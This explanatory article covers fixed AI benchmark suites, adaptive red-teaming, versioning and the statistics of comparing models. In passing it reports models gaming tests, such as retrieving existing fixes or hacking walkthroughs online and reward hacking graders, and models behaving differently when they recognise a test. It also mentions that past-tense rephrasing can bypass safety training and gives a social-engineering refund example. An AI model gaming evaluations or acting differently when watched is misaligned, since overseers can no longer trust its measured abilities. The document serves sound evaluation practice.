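# Fixed AI test suites for comparing models and tracking trends, and how to combine them with adaptive search

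## What a fixed test suite is and what it is asked to do

A fixed test suite is a set of tasks, graders and run conditions that an evaluator freezes under a version number and uses unchanged for every AI model. Such a suite is commonly called a benchmark, which *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) defines as a standardised assessment of particular capabilities or tendencies. Developers run these suites to see whether a new model has improved on the last one, governments use them to track what models can do, and buyers use them to choose between products.

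A suite contains tens to thousands of tasks, while people put the same models to a practically unlimited number of uses. Some evaluators therefore put more of their effort into adaptive search, in which each new probe depends on how the model answered earlier ones. Fixed suites and adaptive search compete for limited time and money, and how to divide a budget between them depends on what evaluators can expect from a fixed suite.

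### From a task to a score

A task is one problem with a defined input and a defined condition for success. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide from the developer of the Claude models, gives an example in which a model must fix a login system that accepts empty passwords. The grader is the program, model or person that decides whether the attempt succeeded. In the example, one grader is a program that runs tests with an empty and a missing password, and another is a language model that rates code quality against written criteria. Human graders are the most trusted, but also the slowest and most expensive.

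A language model on its own only produces text. To repair software, it needs a scaffold, which is software that gives the model tools and runs it in a loop. For example, the model outputs a request for a file, the scaffold returns the file's contents, and the model proposes a change. The loop continues until the model stops or uses up its token budget, the limit on how much text it can read and write in one attempt. A test of an "agent" therefore tests a model and a scaffold together.

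One attempt at one task is a run, and its complete record is a transcript. A model can behave differently from run to run, so evaluators repeat each task and summarise the results in a score. If a model succeeds in 75% of its runs on a task, the chance that it succeeds at least once in three runs is about 98%, and the chance that it succeeds in all three is about 42%. Either number could be reported as the score, so an evaluator who freezes a suite also has to freeze the scoring method.

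### An example of each kind of testing

METR, a research organisation that measures what AI agents can do, maintains a fixed suite of over a hundred tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* uses the suite to estimate each model's time horizon. This is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a human expert, at which the model is predicted to succeed at a stated rate, usually 50% or 80%. When METR enlarged the suite, it changed the label from Time Horizon 1.0 to 1.1 so that readers can tell which set of tasks an estimate is based on.

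A tester using adaptive search might want to know whether a shop's support assistant will grant a refund above its limit. The assistant refuses a plain request but mentions that larger refunds need a manager's approval. The tester writes again, posing as a manager. The assistant asks for a staff number, and the tester makes one up. The tester would not have written that last message without the assistant's previous answer, and a different assistant, refusing in different words, would have led the tester to try something else.

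Software can run the same kind of search. In *Learning-Based Automated Adversarial Red-Teaming for Robustness Evaluation of Large Language Models*, Wei, Chen and colleagues (2025) start from hand-picked prompts and have a language model rewrite them. They keep the rewrites that bring out worse or more novel behaviour, and repeat until the prompt budget runs out or new rewrites add little. *CART* (2026), which describes another automated system, contrasts this kind of budgeted search with "static seed replay", which resends stored prompts unchanged.

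The term "red-teaming" covers such a broad range of practices that it doesn't reliably indicate which kind of testing someone has done. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (2026) notes that the more automated practices blur the line between red-teaming and safety benchmarking. A stored list of attacks that is sent unchanged to every model is a fixed suite, even if its makers call it red-teaming.

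### The coverage objection

Coverage is the share of the situations that matter which a test samples. The main objection to fixed suites is that their coverage is tiny, and an invented example gives a sense of the scale. Suppose that an agent works in 20 task areas, with any of 6 sets of tools, inside any of 5 scaffolds, under 4 token budgets and for 10 kinds of user. That makes

20 × 6 × 5 × 4 × 10 = 24,000 configurations,

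or 240,000 runs at ten runs each. One time-horizon evaluation by METR takes roughly 1,000 runs, less than half a percent of that number. Ten languages would raise the total to 2.4 million.

How much this matters depends on what the evaluator wants to know. Estimating an average takes few runs. If an evaluator draws 1,000 of the configurations at random and runs each once, the overall success rate will be within about three percentage points of the true one (at 95% confidence), and this would also hold for a grid of 24 million. Finding rare failures takes many more runs. If a model fails badly in just one of the 24,000 configurations, a random draw of 1,000 has about a 4% chance of including it. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) derives a harm rate below which no benchmark of feasible size can meet a stated standard of evidence for safety.

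The tasks in a suite are also probably not drawn at random, because people who write suites choose tasks that they can specify and grade. The tasks in METR's suite are self-contained and have success criteria that a program can check, which is not true of most office work. NAAIMES's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), a guide from a network of government bodies in nine countries and the European Union, warns that automating grading pushes evaluators towards whatever a machine can easily score. This makes the sample skewed as well as small, and adding more tasks of the same sort will not correct the skew.

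A fixed test suite also misses situations that nobody listed. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a wide-ranging review of the evidence on AI risks, notes that putting a harmful request into the past tense can be enough to get around a model's safety training. Few test designers would have thought of grammatical tense as a dimension of the grid. The report concludes that it is very difficult to design tests that anticipate every potential failure because the uses of AI are so diverse.

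This part of the objection applies to adaptive search too. Gaikwad (2026), in *A Translational Note on AI Safety Evaluation*, calls it the threat-model coverage gap. An attacker working within a predefined set of harms, automated or not, cannot find a harm that the developers left out. Wei and colleagues, for instance, search for failures in six categories they chose beforehand. Adaptive search can concentrate its runs where earlier answers suggest a weakness, which is an advantage when failures are rare, but it does not cover the grid either.

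### Four claims for fixed suites

The case for fixed suites rests on four claims, none about coverage. The claims need to be considered separately because one can be true of a suite when another is false.

**Comparison across models.** Comparing models by their scores assumes that a difference in score reflects a difference between the models. For this to be true, both models must face the same tasks, the gap must be larger than the variation between runs, and contamination (the presence of test tasks or their answers in a model's training data) must not have favoured one of them. NAAIMES adds that graders and scoring criteria should always be the same, but says the choice of prompts and settings depends on the question. To compare how two models respond to a particular prompt, the evaluator has to keep the prompt constant. If the question is what each model is capable of, a prompt that suits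 only one of them gives a misleading answer, so the evaluator should put comparable effort into elicitation (the work on prompts, tools and settings that brings out a model's full ability). Published scores often fail these conditions, so two developers' scores on the same benchmark may not be comparable. *EvalSafetyGap* (Ulurmak and Kurban, 2026), a survey of 373 studies, observes that organisations use different protocols, attempt budgets and judges, which makes comparison between models difficult.

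A fixed test suite is supposed to be **reproducible**, meaning that a second evaluator who runs it on the same model will get the same result, within sampling error. Exact agreement can't be expected, because outputs vary even at temperature zero, the setting that is supposed to remove randomness. The second evaluator needs the same tasks, code, settings and model, and the model is hard to keep the same. According to NAAIMES, companies that host the same model may serve it with materially different capabilities, for example because some store its parameters at lower numerical precision to save money.

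A fixed test suite should be **auditable**, meaning that an outsider can establish how a score was produced and whether to trust it. This requires the transcripts of the model and of any model used as a grader, the exact versions of the model and the code, and permission to read them. Neither auditability nor reproducibility guarantees the other. Nobody can rerun a model that its developer has withdrawn, but an auditor can still read the transcripts. A rerun will also repeat a grader's mistakes, which reading the transcripts can reveal. Anthropic mentions a grader that expected the answer 96.124991… and penalised 96.12.

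An evaluator who reports a **long-run trend** claims that scores from models released years apart lie on one scale, so that a rise in scores means a rise in ability. This is the most demanding of the four claims because it requires everything that comparison requires, for models that did not exist when the tasks were written. The suite must also avoid saturation, where the best models score so close to the ceiling that it can no longer tell them apart. Contamination must not build up as the tasks circulate online, and elicitation must keep pace with what newer models can use. If the evaluator replaces the suite, they must link the old and new versions, using shared tasks or shared models to put both sets of scores on one scale.

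All four claims could hold for a suite of tasks that nobody cares about. Coverage becomes a problem when a reader infers from them that the higher-scoring model will also do better at some job outside the suite, or that a model with no recorded failures is safe to release. The objection is therefore a strong one against much of what people want to conclude from the claims, though it has little force against the claims themselves.

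### What a model can do and what it tends to do

The inference also depends on whether the question is about capabilities or propensities. *A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement* (Romero, Li and colleagues, 2026) defines capabilities as what a system can do and propensities as what it tends to do. For example, a model that assigns staff to jobs may be able to find the most productive plan and still favour younger workers. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues, 2026), which gives this example, argues that the two kinds of question need different mathematics.

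For a capability, more is always better. A standard model from educational testing gives the probability of success on a task as

P = σ(a(θ − b)), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)).

Here θ is the model's ability, b the difficulty of the task and a the steepness of the curve. P rises with θ and never falls. With a propensity, both too much and too little can do harm, so Romero-Alvarado and colleagues multiply a rising curve by a falling one:

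P = A · σ(a(θ − l)) · σ(a(u − θ)).

Now θ is the strength of the tendency, l and u are the limits of the band in which it helps, and A is a constant that scales the peak to 1. One example offers a choice between a certain $10, a 50% chance of $30 and a 1% chance of $500. The average payoffs are $10, $15 and $5, so the 50% chance of $30 is the best choice. A reckless model takes the 1% chance and an overcautious one takes the certain $10, even if both can do the arithmetic.

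To find out whether a model can do something, a tester can legitimately push hard with better prompts and tools, and a few clean successes are good evidence. Pushing in a propensity test may alter the tendency under study. A propensity test needs to measure how often the behaviour appears under ordinary conditions, which may vary between situations, so testing too few of them does more harm than in a capability test. Some models can also recognise a test and behave differently because of it, as *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* notes. Adaptive search does not measure how often a behaviour occurs. If it takes fifty tailored messages to produce the forbidden refund, the tester has learned that the behaviour is possible, but little about how often customers will encounter it.

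### Who has to choose

Developers have the most room to use both fixed suites and adaptive search. Anthropic recommends that, after every change, developers run suites of tasks their agent already handles, to catch anything that has broken. It also uses AI agents to stress-test its models in long adversarial conversations.

Government institutes have so far written more guidance for fixed suites. The NAAIMES guide excludes red-team testing and propensity evaluations from its scope, but suggests combining several methods in layers. In January 2026, NIST, the US federal standards agency, announced draft guidance in *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*. The announcement acknowledges that automated benchmarks cannot meet every evaluation objective, and recommends them particularly to organisations short of time, expertise or resources.

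That description fits many independent evaluators, and the choice is hardest for them. A time-horizon evaluation takes METR at least one to two weeks, and the organisation already skips some releases for lack of capacity. Staff who spend a month adaptively probing one model can't use that time to extend the series to the next. But Gaikwad argues that closing the coverage gap requires evaluators whose deployment context differs from the developers', and an outside group that only reruns established suites gives up that advantage.

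Auditors mostly judge evidence that other people have produced. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI requires model evaluations to demonstrate internal validity, external validity and reproducibility. A well-kept fixed suite makes reproducibility comparatively easy to show, but external validity, or whether results hold in the real world, is much harder to establish from a fixed suite alone.

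## Choosing what to freeze and when to issue a new version

A score on a fixed suite depends on the model and on the rest of the evaluator's setup. If part of that setup changes while the version number stays the same, readers will attribute the resulting difference in scores to the model. The suite's owner therefore needs a full list of what to freeze and a way to detect changes to anything on it.

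### Tasks and graders

Even task text and files can be hard to keep frozen, because tasks often contain mistakes that somebody will want to repair. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, an audit of the programming benchmark SWE-Bench Pro, estimates that about 30% of the tasks are broken. Suppose 30 of a suite's 100 tasks are impossible to pass because their tests reject correct answers. A model that can solve 70% of sound tasks will score 49%. If the owner repairs the tests without announcing it, the next model of the same ability will score 70%, and a chart of the scores will show a 21-point jump. Readers can trace the jump to the repair more easily if the evaluator publishes results for each task, because the entire gain comes from tasks that every earlier model failed.

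Graders can also be too lenient. In *How to build and maintain an agentic evaluation*, a guide from the AI company Hugging Face, Ghosh, Burtenshaw and colleagues (2026) build a test in which an agent fits curves to the peaks in graphene's light spectrum and reports a ratio that indicates defects. According to a Korean summary of the guide, *Hugging Face가 공개한 에이전트 평가를 위한 구축 가이드* (2026), a script that read off the heights of the peaks without fitting any curves got the expected ratio in all eight tasks. The script would have received full marks if the grader had checked only the ratio, so the team added a check on the fitted values, which an agent taking the same shortcut would fail.

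Errors in the answer key distort some measures more than others. *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026), by researchers at Princeton University, describes a measure of whether agents can tell which tasks they will get right. On a customer-service benchmark with known grading errors, agents that were confident and correct lost marks for overconfidence. When the researchers removed the faulty tasks, almost every agent scored better on this measure.

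If the grader is a language model, its provider may update it without telling the suite's owner. An evaluator can check for this by regrading the same batch of old transcripts before each evaluation. Any consistent change in the marks must come from the grader, since the transcripts are the same.

### Scaffold, tools and internet access

Changing the scaffold can change a score by more than a new generation of models does. One audit of Terminal-Bench 2.1, a set of command-line tasks, kept the OpenAI models fixed and replaced OpenAI's own scaffold, Codex, with Terminus-2. Accuracy fell by up to 29.9 percentage points, according to the Korean summary. The gap narrowed when each task had more time, so the auditors attributed it more to the time limit than to ability. Codex is also a commercial product that changes frequently, so an evaluator who installs the latest release before each evaluation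 does not have a fixed scaffold.

More tools do not always help a model. Salesforce Research's *EvoHarnessBench* gives unchanged models a growing collection of tools, stored instructions and specialist helper agents across 802 tasks. Some leading models failed tasks they had solved with the smaller collection. The largest loss on earlier tasks was 34.7%, after helper agents were added. An owner who adds a search tool to an old suite as a convenience may therefore lower some scores and raise others.

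Internet access is the hardest condition to freeze, because the web changes every day. Cursor, which makes an AI code editor, audited runs on SWE-Bench Pro and found that Anthropic's Opus 4.8 Max had retrieved the existing fix in 63% of its successes instead of working it out. Cursor then sealed the code's revision history and restricted internet access. Opus fell from 87.1% to 73.0%, and Cursor's own model, Composer 2.5, fell from 74.7% to 54.0%. The gap between them grew from 12.4 to 19.0 points, so open access had inflated both scores and hidden part of the gap.

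NIST found similar behaviour in its own evaluation logs, including models that looked up walkthroughs for hacking exercises. It calls this solution contamination. Keeping the tasks out of training data does not prevent it, because the model finds the solution during the run. A public suite with open internet access will probably become easier as people post solutions, and the slow rise in scores will look like progress.

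### Budgets, sampling, repeated runs and hardware

A smaller **token budget** mostly hurts performance on long tasks. A cut shows up as more runs reaching the limit and fewer giving a wrong answer.

**Sampling settings**, such as temperature, control how random a model's choice of words is. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) tested three models on SWE-Bench Verified, a set of 500 repair tasks from real open-source software. DeepSWE-preview, a model trained for programming, solved 31.4% of the tasks at temperature 1.0 and 20.4% at temperature 0, with the same scaffold. Devstral-2 hardly changed, solving 63.5% at 0.2 and 63.8% at 0. A suite that fixes temperature at zero for reproducibility would therefore lower DeepSWE-preview's score considerably while barely affecting Devstral-2's.

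It would also gain little reproducibility. Bjarnason and colleagues ran all 500 tasks ten times in each of twelve configurations, for 60,000 attempts in total. The best and worst of the ten runs differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points, depending on the configuration. The variation was no smaller at temperature zero, where the standard deviation could still exceed 1.5 points. Attempts at the same task often diverged within the first few percent of their text, and small early differences led to different solutions. A gain of two or three points measured from a single run may therefore be due to chance. Averaging six runs reduces a standard deviation of 1.5 points to about 0.6.

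Scores on a single task vary far more between runs than average scores do. In *SaaS-Bench* (2026), which tests agents on business software, three runs of one task scored between 0 and 0.68 out of 1, even though the software started in the same state each time.

Changing the scoring rule can change a score more than chance does. With one scaffold, DeepSWE-preview solved 34.4% of tasks on an average attempt, 52.9% at least once in five attempts, and 15.5% in all five. Switching from the average to counting any task solved at least once would raise its score by 18.5 points.

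**Hardware** matters most when tasks have a time limit. An agent can take fewer steps in that time if its machine is slower or the company hosting the model is busy. METR does not report how long agents take because the time varies so much with the host and set-up. An unrecorded hardware change will show up as extra timeouts, mostly in the longest tasks.

### The model itself

A product name can cover several successive versions of a model, so the evaluator needs to record the exact snapshot and the company that hosted it. Even the right snapshot can perform below its true level. The causes NAAIMES lists include lower numerical precision, bugs in the software that runs the model, a wrongly configured template for formatting conversations, and changes made by the host. Its guide recommends comparing results on a few exploratory tasks with the developer's published scores and investigating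 any large discrepancy.

A control model can reveal many of the other silent changes. The evaluator stores the parameters of one old open-weight model and runs it on their own machines each time they test a new model. If the control's score moves by more than its usual variation, something in the set-up has changed. With six runs each time and a standard deviation of 1.5 points per run, the smallest shift this would reveal is about two points. It would not reveal a fault at a company that hosts some other model.

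### How METR runs its suite

METR's time-horizon evaluations show how these conditions work together. METR first sets up access to the new model. If the weights are public, it looks for a host that serves the model stably and correctly and, because some tasks are private, keeps no data.

The team then works on elicitation, using a small development set of tasks. It chooses a scaffold, such as Claude Code, Codex or one of its own, and adjusts it to remove spurious failures. Hugging Face's graphene test shows what such failures can look like. The model gpt-oss-120b failed 13 times, but 11 times it produced no results file, and only twice did it get the fit wrong. From the score alone, the model would seem bad at fitting curves.

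After elicitation, METR moves to a separate, larger test set and launches six independent runs per task, each with a token and time limit. The runs should take about a day, but in practice the team has to restart some because the infrastructure breaks or a task needs fixing.

METR then checks whether the token budget was sufficient and looks for reward hacking, where a model exploits the grader without doing the task as intended. Language models, keyword searches and people flag suspicious runs, and several human reviewers examine the flagged runs and decide whether to change their scores. With set-up, restarts and review, that day of runs becomes at least one to two weeks of work.

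Keeping the two sets of tasks apart is the most important safeguard here. If the team adjusted the scaffold while watching the test tasks, it would fit the scaffold to those tasks, and the score would overstate how well the model does on others. The procedure still relies on judgement calls, such as which scaffold to use and which failures are spurious, so another competent team with the same tasks could get a somewhat different score.

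Repairing a task during an evaluation, as METR sometimes does, also creates a problem for the series, because earlier models attempted the faulty version. The statistical analysis can contain errors too, so the analysis code belongs on the list of frozen conditions. In March 2026 METR corrected a mistake in regularisation (a technique that stops a fitted curve from following its data too closely) that had affected its measurements.

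### One set-up for all models, or the best for each

METR keeps the tasks constant and chooses a scaffold to suit each model. An evaluator could instead give every model the same scaffold and budget. Equal conditions are suited to comparing models, while eliciting each model's best performance is suited to estimating its ability. The two approaches can produce very different results.

Bjarnason and colleagues tested Devstral-2 and DeepSWE-preview with two scaffolds. With nano-agent, a minimal scaffold that none of the models had seen in training, Devstral-2 solved 63.5% of the tasks and DeepSWE-preview 31.4%. With R2E-Gym, the scaffold on which DeepSWE-preview was trained, they solved 34.9% and 34.4%. An evaluator who had frozen R2E-Gym as the common scaffold would have concluded that the models were equally good, even though Devstral-2 leads by 29 points when each model has the better of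 its two scaffolds.

Equal conditions still have advantages. The evaluator knows the cost in advance, a second team can repeat the work exactly, and nobody can favour a model by working harder on it. They also suit a company that already has a scaffold and wants to know which model works best inside it. The evaluator should report that the result holds only for that scaffold.

Best elicitation is the better choice for measuring how dangerous a model is. Someone planning a cyberattack will pick whichever scaffold works, and a low score from an unsuitable one would give false reassurance. But the score then depends partly on the evaluator's skill and patience. A developer may spend weeks on its own model and an afternoon on a rival's. Scaffolds also improve over the years, so a rise in best-elicited scores reflects progress in both models and scaffolds. That is acceptable if the series tracks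 what AI agents can do at each date. To make a claim about the models alone, the evaluator would have to rerun the old models with the new scaffolds.

It is also unclear when to stop, since more effort or a larger budget might always reveal more ability. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) investigated this for token budgets with the security company Irregular, and describes the work in *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*.

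Each organisation tested models released by the end of November 2025 on a subset of its private hacking tasks. AISI allowed up to 50 million tokens per attempt, and Irregular allowed up to 1,000 turns, or rounds of action and response. Models can hold only a limited amount of text at once, so AISI added a tool that condensed the earlier history, and Irregular did something similar.

Larger token budgets raised success rates for all the models, but the newer ones gained more. The newer models benefited from budgets 10 to 50 times larger than evaluators typically allow. Models solved about 8% of AISI's tasks only when the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens.

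AISI found that each doubling of the token budget added roughly the same number of percentage points. It gives the example of a model that succeeds 5% of the time at 2 million tokens and might reach 30% at 50 million. The budget increases 25-fold, or about 4.6 doublings, so each doubling adds about 5.4 points. The next 5.4 points would require 100 million tokens per attempt. On this pattern, a model's success rate keeps rising with the budget throughout the tested range, so no single rate in that range represents its "full ability".

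Individual runs were affordable. At the 50-million limit, AISI paid about $10 per run on average and at most $60, while some of Irregular's hardest tasks cost nearly $100 per run. An evaluation of 1,000 runs at AISI's average would cost about $10,000.

Irregular proposes choosing a budget by looking at the cost per success, which is the total cost of all attempts divided by the number of successes. As the budget grows, this cost falls at first because more attempts succeed, then rises because the extra tokens go to attempts that have already gone wrong. The budget with the lowest cost per success is sensible for estimating what an attack would cost. It is less suitable as a common budget for a suite, because it can differ between models and may cut off the late successes that matter for estimating the ceiling.

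The study covers only hacking tasks, and AISI says that its samples were too small to estimate the true success rates precisely and that it could not fully separate the scaffold's contribution from the model's. AISI also cites METR results suggesting that the gains may not continue at high budgets for all software engineering tasks. Even so, if newer models gain more from extra tokens, a suite with a small frozen budget will understate how far they have moved ahead of older ones, even though every model has the same limit.

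An evaluator can avoid part of this problem by setting a high token limit and recording how many tokens each success took. The same runs can then be scored at any smaller budget. This method assumes that the model would have worked the same way under a tighter limit, which may be false if the model is given its budget and adjusts its token use to fit.

Ideally, evaluators should run every model in the same simple scaffold, publish those scores as the main series, and add a best-elicited score whenever the question is about danger. Producing both scores roughly doubles the number of runs. An evaluator who can produce only one should choose based on the question. An evaluator who chooses best elicitation should freeze the procedure: which scaffolds the team may try, how many days it may take, which development tasks it may use, and what counts as a sufficient budget.

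### What the official guidance covers

Two government documents from 2026 deal with these choices. One is NIST's January draft, AI 800-2, which covers defining objectives and selecting benchmarks, running the evaluation, and analysing and reporting results. NIST took comments on the draft until the end of March. By early December, its list of news from the responsible centre included no final version.

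Smith (2026) reports in *NIST Seeks Public Input on Draft Best Practices for Automated AI Benchmark Testing* that NIST considers the decision about internet access particularly consequential and asks evaluators to give confidence intervals or standard errors. In the draft, NIST also recommends benchmarks mainly for tasks that are structured, verifiable and stable over time.

The Princeton researchers support the draft but object to its treatment of repeated runs. The draft lists the number of trials per task among the scoring settings, as a trade-off between cost and uncertainty. The researchers want repetition to be a basic requirement, and used five runs per task in their own study of 14 models. They point out that of two models with the same accuracy, one may fail on the same tasks every time, which a user can plan around, while the other fails unpredictably. The spread that Bjarnason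 and colleagues measured also supports requiring repeated runs. Without them, an evaluator can't tell a silent change in the set-up from ordinary variation.

The NAAIMES guide builds on NIST's draft and is for outside evaluators who use existing benchmarks. The network completed it in July 2026, according to AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026). Its most specific advice, on elicitation, is that evaluators should divide the tasks into an exploratory set of two to five items, a tuning set of 70–80% and an evaluation set of 20–30%, with no overlap, and record every setting they try. NAAIMES calls tuning on the data used for the final result one of the most common and consequential mistakes.

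Those proportions are a poor fit for a long-running suite. Out of 100 tasks, only 20 to 30 would count towards the published score, too few to separate models of similar ability. METR instead uses a small development set and a larger test set. NAAIMES describes its percentages as a rule of thumb and says that the absolute size of the exploratory or tuning set usually matters more, so the two approaches are compatible for a large suite. The owner should freeze whichever division they choose, because a task used for tuning can't later serve as a clean test.

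The guide does not cover the extra problems of testing agents, such as scaffold design, and refers readers to NIST and others for these. It also leaves open whether cheaper versions of an evaluation are good practice and what evaluators with little money should do first. Its advice to choose between equal conditions and best elicitation based on the goal doesn't help someone whose suite has to serve several goals.

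### A rule for version numbers

NAAIMES recommends semantic versioning, a software convention that gives each version three numbers, as in 1.0.0. The first number changes when the design changes significantly, the second when something is added or adjusted, and the third when a bug is fixed. This is a good start, but a bug fix can change scores a lot, as it did with the 30 impossible tasks. The guide also does not say when an evaluator needs to rerun old models.

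For a long series, a more useful rule is to base the version number on what must be done to update the old scores.

| Change | What the old scores need | Version |
|---|---|---|
| Correct a grader or the analysis code; remove a broken task | Recalculation from stored transcripts and results | 1.1.0 → 1.1.1 |
| Reword, repair or add tasks; change the scaffold, tools, internet access, token budget, sampling settings or time limits | New runs of the old models | 1.1.1 → 1.2.0 |
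| Test a different ability or redefine the score; make any change after which the old models can't be rerun | No update: the old series ends and a new one starts | 1.2.0 → 2.0.0 |
| Test a new model snapshot or use a new host; add runs to an average | No update: a separate entry or a more precise average | No change |

The first two rows differ in whether the change affects something the model could see. A stored transcript records a model's response to the old task, so it can be graded again, but it can't show how the model would have responded to a new task. A corrected grader also requires new runs if the agent could consult the grader while working, as many programming agents do when they run the tests. Even a repair that needs only recalculation should get a new version number, and the owner should republish the old scores with it.

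When new runs are necessary, the owner should rerun several old models of different ability and from different developers. Moving from nano-agent to R2E-Gym almost halved Devstral-2's score but slightly raised DeepSWE-preview's, so no single correction would have worked for both. The owner should leave any model it does not rerun under the old version number.

METR's move from Time Horizon 1.0 to 1.1 fits the second row, since it enlarged the set of tasks and kept the method. Combined scores need more care. Artificial Analysis' *Coding Agent Index Methodology* describes version 2.1 of an index that averages three benchmarks with equal weight. Two of the three are Terminal-Bench 4.1, with 66 tasks, and FrontierCode-AA 2.0, with 132, so each Terminal-Bench task counts for about 0.5% of the index and each FrontierCode task for about 0.25%. An update to any of the three benchmarks changes what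 the index measures, so the index needs a new version number too, even if its formula stays the same.

Developers withdraw old models, sometimes at short notice. An owner who plans a change from the second row should therefore run the old models on both versions while those models are still available.

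## Comparing two models on the same tasks

When two models score differently on a frozen suite, the evaluator first has to ask whether the gap could be due to chance. Scores vary between runs, and they also depend on which tasks were selected, because another equally good selection might have favoured the other model. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, calls the first source of variation prediction noise and the second data noise. The evaluator can reduce prediction noise by repeating runs, and data noise by adding tasks or comparing the models task by task.

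### Why the same tasks give a sharper comparison

Wang uses the analogy of an exam. If one student gets 50% on this year's exam and another got 60% on last year's, last year's questions may have been easier. If both took the same exam, different questions can't explain the ten-point gap, so it is stronger evidence that the second student is better.

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives the formulas. They use the standard error, which is the typical amount by which an estimate varies through chance. A model that solves a share p of n tasks has a standard error of √(p(1 − p)/n). If the evaluator treats the scores of models A and B as independent, the standard error of the gap is

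SE(unpaired) = √(SE_A² + SE_B²).

For a paired comparison, the evaluator subtracts B's result from A's on each task and works with the differences. If SD is the standard deviation of those differences,

SE(paired) = SD/√n = √(SE_A² + SE_B² − 2r · SE_A · SE_B),

where r is the correlation between the two models' results across tasks. A hard task lowers both results, so its difficulty cancels in the subtraction. The more the models agree on which tasks are hard, the larger r is and the smaller the error. Miller expects r to be positive even for unrelated models, which makes the gain in precision free.

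### A worked example

Suppose that two models each attempt the same 200 tasks once.

| | B solves | B fails | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A solves | 106 | 18 | 124 |
| A fails | 6 | 70 | 76 |
| Total | 112 | 88 | 200 |

A scores 62% and B 56%, a gap of 6 points. The unpaired standard error is

√(0.62 × 0.38/200 + 0.56 × 0.44/200) ≈ 0.049, or 4.9 points.

A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors either side of the estimate, so it runs from −3.6 to 15.6 points. B could be the better model on this analysis.

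In the paired analysis, the difference is +1 on 18 tasks, −1 on 6 and 0 on the other 176. The variance of the differences is 24/200 − 0.06² = 0.1164, and the standard error is √(0.1164/200) ≈ 0.024, or 2.4 points. The interval now runs from 1.3 to 10.7 points and excludes zero. An unpaired comparison would need about 830 tasks per model to be this precise.

Only the 24 tasks on which the models disagree provide evidence about which is better. If the models were equally good, each would be equally likely to win any of those tasks, and a split at least as uneven as 18 to 6 would happen about 2% of the time.

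Pairing helps less when the models disagree on more tasks. Suppose the totals are still 124 and 112, but A alone solves 30 tasks and B alone solves 18. The paired standard error rises to 3.4 points, and the interval, from −0.7 to 12.7, includes zero again. This case is closer to what evaluators usually see. Wang analysed more than 100,000 pairs of models and found that, with one run per task, the paired standard error of a gap is usually about as large as the standard error of one model's score, which is 3.4 points here. Scores of 62% and 56% fit both cases, so readers need the results for each task, or at least the paired standard error, to know which case applies.

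### Why adaptive search loses this gain

Because an adaptive search soon sends two models different probes, the evaluator has no matching results to subtract.

The search also introduces a bias, which is worse than the loss of precision. Miller's unpaired formula still works if two models attempt different random samples from one suite, but an adaptive search picks the probes that look most promising against each model. If it makes A fail 30% of the time and B 20%, A may be the weaker model, or the search may have found an effective attack on A early. The standard error does not account for this, which is one reason attack success rates are hard to compare. Sending B all the probes from the search on A would pair the results, but the search selected those probes because they worked on A.

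Fixed suites have a milder version of this problem when the task list changes. In December 2025, NIST published censorship scores for a Chinese model. It had used a larger set of questions than in its earlier report, and warned that the new scores were not directly comparable with the earlier ones.

### Related tasks and repeated runs

The formulas above assume that each task is a separate piece of evidence. But several questions may be about the same passage, or several bugs may come from the same software project. A model that misreads the passage will probably get several questions wrong.

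Miller corrects for this with a clustered standard error, which accounts for how strongly results within a group are correlated. The reading test DROP has 9,622 questions about 588 passages. For an Anthropic model, clustering raised the standard error from 0.44 to 1.34 points, so the questions gave only as much precision as about 1,000 independent ones. MGSM has 250 mathematics problems, each in ten languages, and its 2,500 questions were equivalent to about 700 independent ones. On RACE-H, another reading test, the standard error grew by only 10%. Evaluators therefore need to calculate the effect for each suite.

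If all groups have the same size m and results within a group have correlation ρ, the effective number of tasks is

n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ).

Suppose the 200 tasks in the worked example come from 50 software projects with four tasks each, and the differences between A and B are correlated at 0.3 within a project. The effective number of tasks is then 105, and the paired standard error rises from 2.4 to 3.3 points, so the 6-point gap is no longer distinguishable from chance.

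Rewordings of one question form a group too. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) therefore resamples whole questions when it estimates uncertainty. It also cites Messing's (2026) finding that the standard errors reported in typical evaluations are 40–60% too small.

Repeated runs of one task are even more closely related. Six runs of 200 tasks produce 1,200 results, but the suite still has only 200 tasks. Miller works through a case in which the tasks' success probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1. The variance between tasks is then 1/12, the average variance between runs of a task is 1/6, and with K runs per task the variance of the score is

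(1/12 + 1/(6K)) / n.

Running each task six times instead of once reduces the variance by 5/9, as much as expanding the suite from 200 to 450 tasks and running each once. Even unlimited runs would reduce it by only two thirds. An evaluator who treated all 1,200 results as independent would report a standard error nearly 40% too small.

Repeating runs helps more in a paired comparison, because pairing has already removed much of the variation between tasks. On HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, Wang estimates that an unpaired comparison with one run per task can detect a gap of about 11 points. Either pairing or averaging over repeated runs lowers the detectable gap to 8 points, and doing both lowers it to between 2 and 4.

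Setting the temperature to zero is no substitute for repeated runs, even where it removes the variation between them. In Miller's example of true-or-false questions, a model at temperature zero always correctly answers a question it would otherwise get right 60% of the time, and always misses one it would get right 40% of the time. This triples the variance between tasks from 1/12 to 1/4, which equals the total variance of a single run at the normal temperature. Repeated runs can no longer reduce it.

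Evaluators can also calculate in advance how many tasks they need. To have an 80% chance of detecting a true gap δ, with a 5% risk of a false alarm, they need about

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × V/δ²

independent tasks, where V is the variance of the differences. With V = 1/9, which Miller considers reasonable, detecting a gap of 3 points takes about 970 tasks. In the worked example, V is 0.1164 and the suite can reliably detect gaps of about 6.8 points or more. If the true gap is 6 points, a repeat with 200 new tasks would detect it only about 70% of the time.

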